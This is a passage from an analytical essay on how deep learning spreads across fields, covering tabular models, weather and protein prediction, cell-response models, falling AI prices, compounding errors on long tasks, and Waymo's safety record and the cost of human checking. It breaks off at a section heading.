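A bank's loan table might have one row per customer and columns for income, age, postcode and whether the customer repaid. Neighbouring columns may be unrelated, whereas neighbouring pixels in an image usually belong to the same object. Designs that work well on images and text therefore have no obvious pattern to use in such a table.

For years the leading method for tables was gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree sorts rows with simple questions, such as whether income is below $30,000, and makes the same prediction for every row in the same group. Boosting adds trees one at a time, each trained to predict the errors left by the earlier ones. Suppose a customer spent $100 and the first tree predicts $60. If the second tree predicts the $40 error exactly and the program adds half of it, the prediction rises to $80, and the third tree is trained to predict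 the remaining $20 error.

Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022), in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, compared tree-based models with neural networks on 45 datasets of up to 10,000 training rows. They tried about 400 combinations of settings per dataset, and the trees did better however many they allowed. To find out why, they smoothed out abrupt jumps in the training outcomes. This made the trees much less accurate but hardly affected the networks, so the networks had probably not been learning the jumps. Real tables contain many such jumps, for example where a discount starts at age 65. Useless columns also harmed simple networks more than trees. A tree can ignore a column by never splitting on it, while a network has to learn to shrink that column's weights.

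TabPFN, a family of transformers from the company Prior Labs, does not require training a new network for each table. Programmers write a generator that produces artificial tables, each with its own hidden rule linking the columns to the outcome. *OmniTabBench* (2026) puts the number of these tables in the millions. In pretraining, the transformer reads some complete rows of an artificial table and predicts the missing outcomes in others. A bank can then feed in its own table, and the model predicts the unknown outcomes without any change to its weights.

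Pretraining pushes the model's predictions towards

p(y | x, D) = Σ p(y | x, r) p(r | D), summed over all rules r

where D is the bank's table, x is a new customer, y is the outcome and r is a rule that the generator might have used. Suppose there are only two possible rules. Under one, the customer has a 10 percent chance of default, and under the other 50 percent. If the bank's table makes the first rule three times as likely as the second, the prediction is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 50 = 20 percent. TabPFN never lists the rules, but learns to produce roughly this answer directly. It will do badly on a table whose real rule is unlike anything the generator tends to invent.

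The first TabPFN could handle 1,000 rows and 100 columns. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes a version for a million rows and 6,000 columns. Synthetic data is easy enough to generate that it can be used in huge amounts, and *Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning* (2026) estimates that comparable models were pretrained on 40 billion to more than 100 billion rows.

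On TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets with up to 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 ranks first of 89 methods. It leads AutoGluon, a system that automatically tunes and combines many models, by 130 Elo points, equivalent to winning about two in three comparisons. These are the developer's own figures, but the advantage over trees also appears in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026). There, the previous version of TabPFN beat CatBoost, a leading tree method, on 13 of 14 datasets about loan defaults and 6 of 7 about the size of the losses.

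TabArena splits its rows at random, so the test rows resemble the training rows. Making predictions for a newly opened hospital from other hospitals' data is harder. *Beyond IID* (2026) tested 11 methods on 142 datasets, including some where the test data was a whole group, such as a country or a hospital, or everything after a certain date. Pretrained table models led on small datasets with random splits, but trees and ordinary neural networks, trained separately on each dataset, led on grouped data and on tables with more than 100,000 rows. Prior Labs took part in the study, which makes the results unfavourable to pretrained models more credible.

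TabPFN-3.5 narrowed those gaps but did not close them. According to Prior Labs, carefully tuned ordinary neural networks, without pretraining, now get the best results on grouped, time-ordered and large data, so deep learning leads there too. Large tables remain a problem for the pretrained model because its running time grows with the square of the number of rows once a table passes about 128,000 rows. These benchmarks don't measure how many banks have replaced their tree-based models.

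Forecasting a series of numbers, such as a shop's daily sales, has changed in a similar way. The simplest older method repeats the value from the same point in the last season, and ARIMA, a standard statistical method, predicts from recent values and recent errors. In *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026), the pretrained model TimesFM 3.0 had errors 30 to 49 percent lower than the seasonal method's on eight categories of short-range forecasts. The seasonal method is a weak baseline, but *t₀* (2026) notes that pretrained models also systematically beat traditional statistical systems on the public leaderboards. Designs specialized for forecasting seem to matter little. *Revisiting the Generic Transformer* (2026) found that a plain transformer scored within about 2 percent of three leading forecasting models, and TabPFN-3.5, with no fine-tuning on time series, beat an earlier TabPFN built specifically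 for them. Some published scores are inflated because the models had already seen part of the test data. *TS-ICL* (2026) left two well-known models out of its main comparison for this reason, citing overlaps of 28 and 10 percent.

### Weather

A physics-based forecast divides the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid and calculates how air, heat and moisture move through it. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs the leading system of this kind. Learned models train on reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that uses a physics model to fill the gaps between old observations. ECMWF's reanalysis, ERA5, gives hourly values back to 1940 at a grid spacing of about 31 kilometres.

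Lang and Magnusson explain in *AIFS ENS becomes operational* that a learned weather model is trained to predict the next state of the atmosphere from the current one. To forecast several days ahead, the model uses each prediction as the starting point for the next. The first such models matched or beat physics-based forecasts on average but produced overly smooth weather maps. As in image generation, training on squared error pushes predictions towards an average of the possible outcomes. If a storm is equally likely to hit a town with winds of 30 metres per second or to miss it and leave winds of 10, the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is 20.

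Newer models produce an ensemble, a set of different forecasts that together show the range of possible weather. A common score for ensembles is the continuous ranked probability score:

CRPS = average |X − y| − ½ × average |X − X′|

X and X′ are forecasts drawn from the ensemble, y is what happened, and a lower score is better. Suppose two forecasts give 30 and 34 degrees and the temperature reaches 35. The average error is 3. The average difference between two draws is 2, because they differ by 4 degrees half the time and are the same otherwise. Subtracting half of that difference from the average error gives a score of 3 − 1 = 2. A single forecast of 32 would have scored 3, so the ensemble does better by including the possibility of hotter weather.

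*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) uses this and other scores to compare ECMWF's physics ensemble with two learned ones, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2. It covers temperatures over all land in 2022 and defines a record as any temperature above the 1979–2017 maximum for that place, month and time of day. It also includes the physics ensemble after a standard statistical correction, which is closer to what weather services issue.

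| Measure | Physics | Physics, corrected | WeatherGen | WeatherNext 2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Improvement in CRPS, three days ahead | – | 14% | 17% | 25% |
| Improvement in forecasting whether a record occurs, three days ahead | – | 14% | 21% | 24% |
| Records expected for every 100 that occurred, three days ahead | 68 | 139 | 104–106 | 103 |
| Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble, all lead times | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |

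With the correction, the physics ensemble misses fewer records but produces many false alarms. The learned models avoid both problems.

An earlier global study by Zhang and colleagues had concluded the opposite, that learned models underestimate record heat. Wessel and colleagues attribute the difference to how that study compared the models. It mostly tested learned models that issue a single, averaged forecast against a single run of the physics model, which is not averaged and so sometimes overshoots. Looking only at days when a record fell favours forecasts that overshoot, because their errors on other days are not counted.

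This explanation is convincing for heat, though the new study covers only one year. Evidence on other kinds of weather points the same way. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) scores single forecasts by how much information they contain about extremes, and finds that the learned model GraphCast beat ECMWF's high-resolution physics run for every variable, type of record and lead time in the study. The results for wind were fairly close, with the physics run still the best of four models at 19 percent of locations, compared with 26 percent for GraphCast and 28 percent for FuXi, another learned model.

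ECMWF has used its own learned model, AIFS, in daily operations since 25 February 2025. On 1 July 2025 it added an ensemble of 51 forecasts, which ECMWF (2025) reports beats physics-based models by up to 20 percent on measures such as surface temperature. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that adding physical limits on the model's outputs, which can rule out impossible values such as negative rainfall, substantially improved its rain forecasts. The second version of AIFS also forecasts waves and snow cover.

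The physics model still runs alongside AIFS, partly out of caution. AIFS also started with a coarser grid, and most learned models need physics-based systems to supply their training data and turn the latest observations into a starting state. The physics model is improving too, and a recent upgrade cut the number of large errors in its temperature and wind forecasts for the northern mid-latitudes and Arctic by about 10 percent. Learned models have taken over much of the forecasting step, but the rest of the forecasting system is still in place.

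### Molecules

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein can do. Working out one structure in the laboratory could take months or years. Earlier programs predicted a structure by copying that of a related protein or searching for the shape with the lowest energy, and they often failed when no close relative was known. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 made much more accurate predictions than these programs.

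Protein structure suited deep learning unusually well. Since 1971, biologists have deposited the structures they solve in the public Protein Data Bank, which held about 170,000 by 2020. The sequences of related proteins are a second source of information about structure, because of how proteins evolve. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation that makes one bulkier often survives only if another makes its partner smaller. Pairs that change together across thousands of related sequences are therefore likely to be close together in the folded protein, even if they are far apart on the chain. Databases contain many millions of sequences, which are much cheaper to collect than structures.

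The field also had a score that everyone accepted. Every two years since 1994, organisers of the CASP contest have asked teams to predict structures that laboratories have solved but not yet published. The main measure is

GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

where P₁ is the percentage of amino acids within 1 ångström (a ten-millionth of a millimetre) of their true position, P₂ the percentage within 2, and so on. A prediction with 70, 90, 98 and 100 percent scores 89.5. AlphaFold 2 had a median of 92.4 in 2020. On the hardest targets it reached 87, while the best team in 2016 had managed about 40.

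Drug effects are much harder to predict. A drug must bind strongly to its target, reach the right tissue, avoid affecting thousands of other proteins and change the course of the disease. AlphaFold 3 can predict how a small molecule fits into a protein, but that covers only part of the first requirement. Laboratories measure binding in different ways, and companies keep many of their failures private. Whether a drug will change the course of the disease is the hardest part to predict. More than 90 percent of drug candidates that enter clinical trials fail, often because hitting the target does not change the disease in enough patients (Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma*).

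New materials are an intermediate case, because a model's proposals can be scored clearly but the score measures only part of what users want. Physicists can calculate a crystal's energy from quantum mechanics, so a model can train on as many calculated examples as its developers have the computing power to produce. In 2023 DeepMind used this approach to propose 2.2 million crystals, about 380,000 of which it classed as stable. But the calculation assumes a perfect crystal at absolute zero. A chemist cannot learn from it how to make the material, or whether a battery containing it will survive a thousand charges, which depends on defects and manufacturing. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri reviewed the proposals in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful.

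### Cells

A cell's genes are active to different degrees, and biologists can measure this activity in single cells by counting RNA molecules. They can also raise or lower the activity of a chosen gene and record what happens to all the others. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes and many cell types, so nobody can test every combination. Researchers could use a model that predicted the results to decide which experiments are worth doing.

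Several teams pretrained transformers on millions of cells with this aim. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested five such models and two other deep networks. One dataset recorded what happened when researchers activated 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes together. The models trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the other half. The rival was simple addition:

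predicted activity = activity with A + activity with B − normal activity

If a third gene's activity is normally 5 on a logarithmic scale, 6 when A is activated and 4.5 when B is, adding the two changes gives a prediction of 5.5 when both are activated. Every deep model had a substantially larger error than this formula. Addition cannot detect pairs with surprising joint effects, so a learned model should help there, but the deep models were no better at finding these pairs than assuming that nothing changes. For single-gene changes absent from the training data, no deep model consistently beat predicting the average response to all the other changes.

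The study used only four datasets, all from cancer cells, but other studies reached similar conclusions. In *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) beat the leading deep models with a simple baseline, and *Systema* found that averages did about as well as three established models across ten datasets. Averages are hard to beat because many genetic changes set off a similar general reaction in the cell.

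Replies have concentrated on how models are scored. In *Gradient-aware modeling advances AI-driven prediction of genetic perturbation effects*, Zhu and Jerby (2025) argue that common measures make trivial models look predictive, and propose instead scoring how well a model ranks possible experiments. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review, notes that foundation models do better on some measures and treats the question as open.

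The same difficulty appeared in a public contest. Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that almost every model did worse than a simple baseline on average error. The rules did not penalise this, so leading teams concentrated on the other two measures. Teams could raise their score on one of these by making all the predicted changes larger. The winning team combined a pretrained network with ordinary statistics, such as how often each gene had responded in the training data.

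Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) sets out six measures and a harder task. Teams had to predict how reducing a gene's activity would affect types of cell they had seen only in their normal state. DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) reports that the leading teams all started from the results of real experiments in other cells and adjusted them. Of the 300 genes in the test, 277 already appeared in public data for one much-studied cell line.

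The sequencing company Illumina won with a score of 0.44, which it credits to its Billion Cell Atlas, a very large private collection of such experiments (Illumina, 2026). Two independent researchers with no pretrained model or laboratory came second with 0.33. They had put 222 public datasets from 128 studies into a common format. The drug company Xaira came third with almost the same score. It combined the output of its model, which was trained on more than 37 million cells, with existing experiments and corrected it statistically.

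The leading models still mostly predicted what cells have in common. According to DeepTech深科技, their predictions for the same gene in different cell types had a similarity of 0.77 to 0.89, compared with only 0.55 for the measured responses. In validation, Illumina's model typically predicted about 500 significantly changed genes, while the experiments found a few dozen.

CellGemma, which Google DeepMind and university partners released on 1 December 2026, addresses the first of these weaknesses. Wang and colleagues subtract the average response from the training data, so the model learns only how each case differs from that average. They compared it with eight other methods in 32 tests. Because repeating an experiment does not give identical results, they expressed the results as a share of the achievable signal. CellGemma recovered 49 percent, compared with 33 percent for the average response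 and 31 percent for the best published model of similar breadth.

The model also passed a small practical test, a search of 15,000 compounds for ones that would make thyroid cancer cells display more of a protein that engineered immune cells attack. In the laboratory, some of its suggestions increased the protein and helped the immune cells kill the cancer cells, though the effect varied between cell lines. The 2025 finding therefore no longer holds for every deep model. But the comparison did not include the leading entries from the 2026 contest, and *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* showed in July that a method without a neural network could match several deep models on four datasets.

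### Why a large dataset is not enough

The amount of data alone does not explain these results. AlphaFold 2 trained on about 170,000 protein structures and CellGemma on 564 million cell profiles.

| Problem | Volume | Signal against noise | Stability of the process | Score | Known physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structure | 170,000 structures, many millions of sequences | Strong | Folding obeys the same rules everywhere | Blind contest | Limits the possible shapes |
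| Weather | Decades of hourly maps | Strong for several days, then fades | Same physics, slowly changing climate | Later observations | Supplies training data and starting states |
| Business tables | Often small, but synthetic tables are unlimited | Varies | Customers and rules change | Clear if the test resembles real use | None |
| Cell responses | Hundreds of millions of cells, few distinct experiments | Weak | Differs between cell types | Disputed | Little that is usable |

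The number of cells is misleading because a thousand cells with the same genetic change are close to one example measured a thousand times. CellGemma's fine-tuning data cover 15,905 different interventions in 235 cell lines. Changing each of 20,000 genes, one at a time, in all those lines would take 4.7 million experiments, not counting drugs or pairs of genes. Averaging 1,000 cells cuts random error by a factor of about 32, but it cannot remove consistent differences between laboratories, which is why the runners-up in the 2026 contest put so much work into reconciling their datasets.

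Business tables show that deep learning can work in a field without known physical laws, as long as programmers can generate artificial examples varied enough to resemble the real ones. Tables are also the clearest example of how performance suffers when data change across places or over time. The same pretrained models that beat other methods when the data are split at random into training and test sets lose some of their advantage when the test data come from a new hospital or a later year. Cells pose a similar problem, because a response measured in one cell type may not occur in another.

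A trusted score matters partly because it directs researchers' effort. Protein researchers spent 26 years improving against a measure they could not easily game, whereas cell researchers found in 2025 that they could raise one of their scores by exaggerating. Four fields are too few to separate the effects of five factors, but weak signals and disputed scores seem to have held back cell models more than limits on computing power or model size.

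### General models that call specialised tools

In all four fields, the best predictions come from specialised models, but a general language model can increasingly operate them. If a shop owner wants a sales forecast, a chatbot that can run code can clean the records, call TabPFN or fit a set of decision trees, and explain the result. It can also fetch an ECMWF forecast or run AlphaFold on a protein sequence. In robotics, GPT-6 Astra similarly supervised a smaller trained controller.

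Language models already do some of the work around the predictions. Arc Institute uses AI agents to find, clean and standardise single-cell data for training other models, and agents compete alongside ordinary models on the forecasting leaderboards. They are not yet dependable at every such job. *Beyond IID* reports limited success using agents to select and prepare datasets, and people verified every result.

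The alternative is to train one model on both text and time series, as *Chronicle* (2026) describes. Mixing the two slightly lowered the model's forecasting scores but improved its results on tasks that need both. Calling a tool avoids that trade-off and lets developers replace the forecaster without retraining the language model.

When a chatbot uses a specialized tool to make a prediction, whether this counts as the spread of deep learning depends on the tool. AlphaFold and TabPFN are deep networks, so deep learning has reached their fields whether or not a chatbot runs them. If the chatbot fits gradient-boosted trees or runs a physics simulation, deep learning does part of the analyst's job but does not make the prediction. Neither case is evidence that a single trained model can handle every kind of data.

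Economically, it matters more whether deep learning lets people do something new than whether it makes existing work more convenient. A small laboratory gains a new line of research if it can combine data from a hundred studies that it could not have combined otherwise. This is a larger gain than the slight convenience a meteorologist gets from asking a chatbot for a forecast that is already available on another screen.

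## Cost and reliability

The second test of a general-purpose technology is that it keeps improving. Improvement matters most to an application sector when it makes the technology cheaper than the alternative and reliable enough for the job. Learned weather models meet both conditions, but GPT-6 Astra meets neither when used to control robots.

### What a unit of AI work costs

Developers usually charge by the token. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million input tokens, $40 per million output tokens, and $0.20 per million input tokens stored from an earlier request. These prices have to cover the cost of chips, memory, buildings, electricity and research.

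Electricity is a small part of the price of output tokens. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) puts the energy for one output token at 0.0001 to 0.002 watt-hours. Even at the top of that range, a million tokens take 2 kilowatt-hours, which cost about 20 cents at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

For many jobs, the largest cost is the time of the person who checks the result. Suppose a law firm has Fable 5.2 review a contract, and a lawyer's assistant who costs $60 an hour checks the review. The quantities are invented:

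| Item | Quantity | Cost |
|---|---:|---:|
| New input | 100,000 tokens | $0.80 |
| Stored input | 900,000 tokens | $0.18 |
| Output | 50,000 tokens | $2.00 |
| Human checking | 15 minutes | $15.00 |
| Total | | $17.98 |

If token prices fell by 90 percent, the total cost would fall by only 15 percent, to $15.30. Cheaper tokens matter more where a computer can do the checking, or where not every result needs checking.

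### How fast prices are falling

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured how the price of a fixed level of performance changed between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price on offer, then fitted

ln(price) = β₀ + β₁ × ln(s / (1 − s)) + β₂t

where s is the share of questions the model got right and t is time in years. At a constant score, the price falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) a year, so a β₂ of −1.6 means a fivefold fall.

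Among the models that offered the best value, the price of a given task fell 5- to 10-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $100 today would cost between $1 and $4 in two years. Across all models, the decline was slower by almost a factor of two, which Gundlach and colleagues attribute to developers pursuing other goals, such as speed. After 1960, computers became about 21 percent cheaper each year.

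To isolate technical progress, they looked at open-weight models, where competition keeps prices close to cost, and divided out the falling price of hardware. This left a gain of about threefold a year, which they attribute to better algorithms, broadly defined to include better training data. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, cites the threefold figure as evidence of steady improvement. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the figure as 3.22 on a test of graduate-level science questions, with a 90 percent interval from 1.54 to 6.75, and puts the hardware gain at only about 1.3-fold a year.

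Other estimates of the total price decline range from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues get lower numbers partly because they count the tokens each model uses. A newer model may cost less per token but use far more tokens while reasoning. The higher estimates also cover the first months after ChatGPT's release, when prices may have fallen unusually fast. Developers achieve part of any decline by spending more on training so that a smaller model can do the same work, and they have to recover that money.

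Prices at the frontier, by contrast, are rising. Gundlach and colleagues find that the cost of running the most capable models on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year, as models grew and reasoned for longer. About half of the measured progress on the science test was associated with higher spending per question. OpenAI once spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model on a set of abstract puzzles. In June 2026 Anthropic priced its new top models at twice the rate of its previous flagship, according to *Behold Mythos!*, though it has since cut the price of Fable by a fifth.

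A bank that uses a model to sort complaints needs the same ability every year, so it gets the whole saving when the price of that ability falls. A company that always wants the best model, or that gives its model longer jobs, may pay more each year. If the price of a given piece of work falls to a fifth and the company orders ten times as much, its bill doubles.

### Shortages of memory and power

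Demand for AI has driven up the cost of the hardware it runs on. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports that worldwide revenue from DRAM, the working memory of computers, rose 369 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while shipments rose only about 4 percent. The average price therefore increased about 4.5-fold.

TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory and flash storage will take 47 percent of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027. It also projects that their total capital spending will grow by half in 2027. These forecasts imply that spending on everything else, including processors and buildings, would fall by about 9 percent.

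More expensive memory slows the fall in AI's cost but need not reverse it. If memory made up a fifth of the cost of running a model before its price rose 4.5-fold, the total cost would rise by 70 percent, and a threefold gain in efficiency would still make each task more than 40 percent cheaper than before. The memory shortage does more harm to companies that cannot get the hardware at all. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, reports that price growth slowed sharply in late 2026, but industry sources expect leading manufacturers' supply to shrink by 30 to 50 percent over the next two to three quarters.

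Forecasts for the end of the memory shortage differ less than the headlines suggest. TrendForce expects prices to level off in 2027 and fall in 2028 (Morales, 2026, *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim*). The head of Team Group, a memory company, expects the worst to last until mid-2027 and doubts that supply will match demand before late 2028 (Herbst, 2026, *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*).

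The supply of power affects how much AI work can be done more than it affects the price of that work. At 0.0005 watt-hours per token, a middling estimate, one gigawatt of electricity can produce at most about 2 trillion tokens an hour. Better efficiency raises that limit, but it doesn't necessarily save energy. If each token needs a third as much energy and people use five times as many tokens, total consumption rises by two thirds. New power stations and grid connections can take years to build, while demand for tokens can grow in weeks.

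### Why long tasks are demanding

A system that rarely makes mistakes can still fail most long tasks. If each step succeeds independently with probability q, a task of n steps succeeds with probability qⁿ. With 99 percent success per step, a 100-step task succeeds about 37 percent of the time.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
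| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Each tenfold increase in length requires a tenfold reduction in errors to keep the same chance of success.

Real errors are seldom independent. With 99 percent success per step, a 100-step task contains one error on average. The success rate would be about 37 percent if errors were independent, but 50 percent if they always came in pairs, with two in half the tasks and none in the rest. However, a wrong assumption early in a task can ruin every later step.

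Checking for errors and retrying make a long task much more likely to succeed. Suppose a task has 100 steps, each with a 1 percent chance of error, so that it succeeds about 37 percent of the time. If a check at each step catches 90 percent of errors, never rejects correct work, and lets the system try again, only about 1 step in 1,000 goes wrong unnoticed, and the success rate rises to about 90 percent. Checking only at the end helps less. With a perfect final check and three complete attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 75 percent, at up to three times the cost of a single attempt.

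Recovery also depends on whether the mistake can be undone, which is possible for a programmer who can restore yesterday's code but not for a company that has already emailed its customers. A model that checks its own work may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the error, so tests and proof checkers, which work differently from the model, are often more useful than having the model check again.

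### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on whole freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, product designs, animations and data analysis. Each of the 240 projects included the client's brief, the input files and a professional's finished work. Half of the projects had taken the professional more than 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200. Trained evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the professional's.

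In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2, compared with 21.3 percent for its Opus 5.5 and 20.8 percent for GPT-6 Astra.

Compounding may help explain why the score rose so quickly. If every project consisted of 100 independent steps, a success rate of 2.5 percent would correspond to an error rate of 3.6 percent per step, and a success rate of 41.3 percent to an error rate of 0.9 percent. Cutting the error rate to a quarter would have raised the number of completed projects more than sixteenfold. The projects do not divide so neatly, but the same effect would appear in any long task where one serious mistake spoils the result.

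The index measures complete automation, so a draft that saves a designer most of a day counts as a failure if the client would not accept it as it stands. Mazeika and colleagues excluded physical labour, projects that require talking to people, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. The final set covers 23 of the 64 categories on the freelance platform Upwork. Each project in the index also comes with a complete brief, whereas employees spend much of their time finding out what the job is.

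### Driverless cars

A driverless car has to handle a long series of situations with little chance to undo a mistake. In 2009, Google started the project that became Waymo, which opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By early 2023, its cars had driven their first million miles with nobody at the wheel, and Waymo (2023) published an analysis of those miles. Waymo reports 271.3 million such miles up to June 2026.

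Much of the delay comes from the long tail, the many situations that are individually rare but collectively common. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of strange situation, each of which occurs once in 10 million miles on average. A car would encounter one about every 10,000 miles, but a fleet that had driven a million miles would have encountered only about 95 of the 1,000 kinds. After 271 million miles, it would have encountered each kind about 27 times. If each kind occurred only once in a billion miles, the fleet would have missed about three quarters of them after 271 million miles.

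Proving that a self-driving car is safe takes a long time. American roads have roughly one death per 80 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that its cars are no deadlier, a company would need them to drive about 240 million miles, three times that distance, without a death. The evidence also becomes outdated as the company changes the software, a point that MIT researcher Bryan Reimer makes about Waymo's record in Sataua (2026), *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*.

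The evidence is already strong for less extreme outcomes. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. It also reports 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries, about three where human drivers would have had 58. These are the company's own comparisons, and the human figures exclude freeways.

*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026), an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and counts only crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police. By this measure, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix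 and 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4 percent higher.

Waymo lost its driverless freeway service despite good average performance. In April and May 2026 its cars drove into closed construction zones 13 times on three days, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles and updated their software, but on 5 November three cars entered another closure. California then barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard", and Waymo stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide. The company told Sataua that the latest incidents had caused no injuries or collisions.

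Waymo said in May that its cars safely passed construction zones more than 10,000 times a day (SFist, 2026). The 13 failures occurred over 38 days, which makes about 380,000 passages and a failure rate of around 1 in 29,000. The rate on freeways must have been higher, since the 10,000 probably includes many zones on ordinary streets. The failures also came in clusters, with seven on a single day. If one human driver misreads a row of cones, others may still read it correctly, but thousands of cars with the same software can all make the same mistake. Waymo has also had trouble with flooded roads, school buses and a blackout that switched off San Francisco's traffic lights, according to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*.

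Waymo relies on more than its driving software to cope with such surprises. Its cars combine cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, so one type of sensor can make up for another's weaknesses. The cars also use detailed maps that show where to expect lanes and traffic lights, and roadworks are hard partly because they make these maps wrong. Waymo also needs permission for new areas and vehicles. In *Advice Letter 0004*, it seeks approval of a safety plan for an expansion that includes San Diego, Sacramento and a new type of car. A driverless service therefore spreads more slowly than a chatbot, which can reach a new city without local preparation.

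When a self-driving car's software can't determine with confidence what to do, remote staff usually answer questions or suggest a route and leave the steering to the car. Futurism reports about 70 remote staff for 3,000 Waymo cars, or roughly one for every 40. If each cost $30 an hour, they would add about 75 cents to the hourly cost of each car, compared with $30 for a driver in each car. It is unclear how much the cars depend on this help. For *Remote Back Seat Operators*, Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven companies how often staff intervene, and all refused to answer. The staff can also introduce errors. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote worker gave it wrong information.

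A driverless taxi still has a taxi's other costs, including the cost of driving without passengers. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo completed about 1.5 million driverless rides in California in September 2026, but that nearly half of its miles carry no passenger. The fare for each mile with a passenger therefore has to cover the cost of driving almost two miles.

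### When checking costs less than doing

A company can profit from an AI system that fails more often than it succeeds. Suppose a person can do a job for h dollars, an AI attempt costs a, checking it costs k, and the attempt succeeds with probability p. If the check catches every failure and a person then does the job from scratch, using the AI saves money when

a + k + (1 − p)h < h, or a + k < p × h

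The median project price in the Remote Labor Index is $200. If an AI succeeds at 2.5 percent of projects at that price, it is worth trying only if the attempt and the check together cost less than $5. At a 41.3 percent success rate, they can cost up to $83. An AI that fails at most projects can therefore be worth trying if an expert can recognise a failure within an hour.

Some failures will get past the check. If a share m of them does, and each does damage worth L dollars, the condition becomes

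a + k < p × h − (1 − p) × m × (L − h)

The table gives the most that a client could spend on the attempt and the check for the same $200 project, with p at 41.3 percent:

| Damage from a missed failure | Check misses 5% | Check misses 1% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| $1,000 | $59 | $78 |
| $2,000 | $30 | $72 |
| $5,000 | Never worthwhile | $54 |

This calculation assumes that people never make mistakes, which biases it somewhat against the AI, but it still explains much of why tolerance for error differs between sectors. An awkward sentence in a draft letter does little harm and is easy to spot, while a wrong drug dose can be fatal and may look plausible. A hospital could reasonably use the same model to draft letters but not to set doses.

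The cost of checking varies as much as the cost of errors. Anyone can see whether a logo looks right, and a computer can run a program's tests for almost nothing. An accountant may have to rebuild most of a financial model to check it. Mazeika and colleagues report that trained evaluators could judge projects fairly quickly, but the evaluators could compare each project with a professional's finished version, which a real client would not have. The paper's measure of savings counts the AI's cost only on projects it completes, so it leaves out the cost of failed attempts and of identifying them.

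People also get worse at checking as failures become rarer. IIHS warns that drivers who supervise partly automated cars tire of watching and trust the system too much. An office worker who has approved 500 correct invoices in a row may barely read the next one. If a better model makes half as many errors but the reviewer misses twice as large a share of them, just as many get through. A company can counter this by planting known errors to test its reviewers, or by sending them only the cases the model flags as uncertain, as Waymo does with its remote staff. The second method works only if the model flags the cases it is likely to get wrong, and the cars that drove into construction zones often had not detected the zones.

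## Why users must invent before they benefit

Even when a model is cheap and accurate enough for a job, its users have to work out how to fit it into their business. Bresnahan and Yin, in *Adoption of New Information and Communications Technologies in the Workplace Today*, borrow the engineering term "enabling technologies" for such tools, because they permit the invention of applications but do not direct it. People who know the work have to do the inventing, which can be harder than buying the model.

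### A hospital that can predict heart attacks

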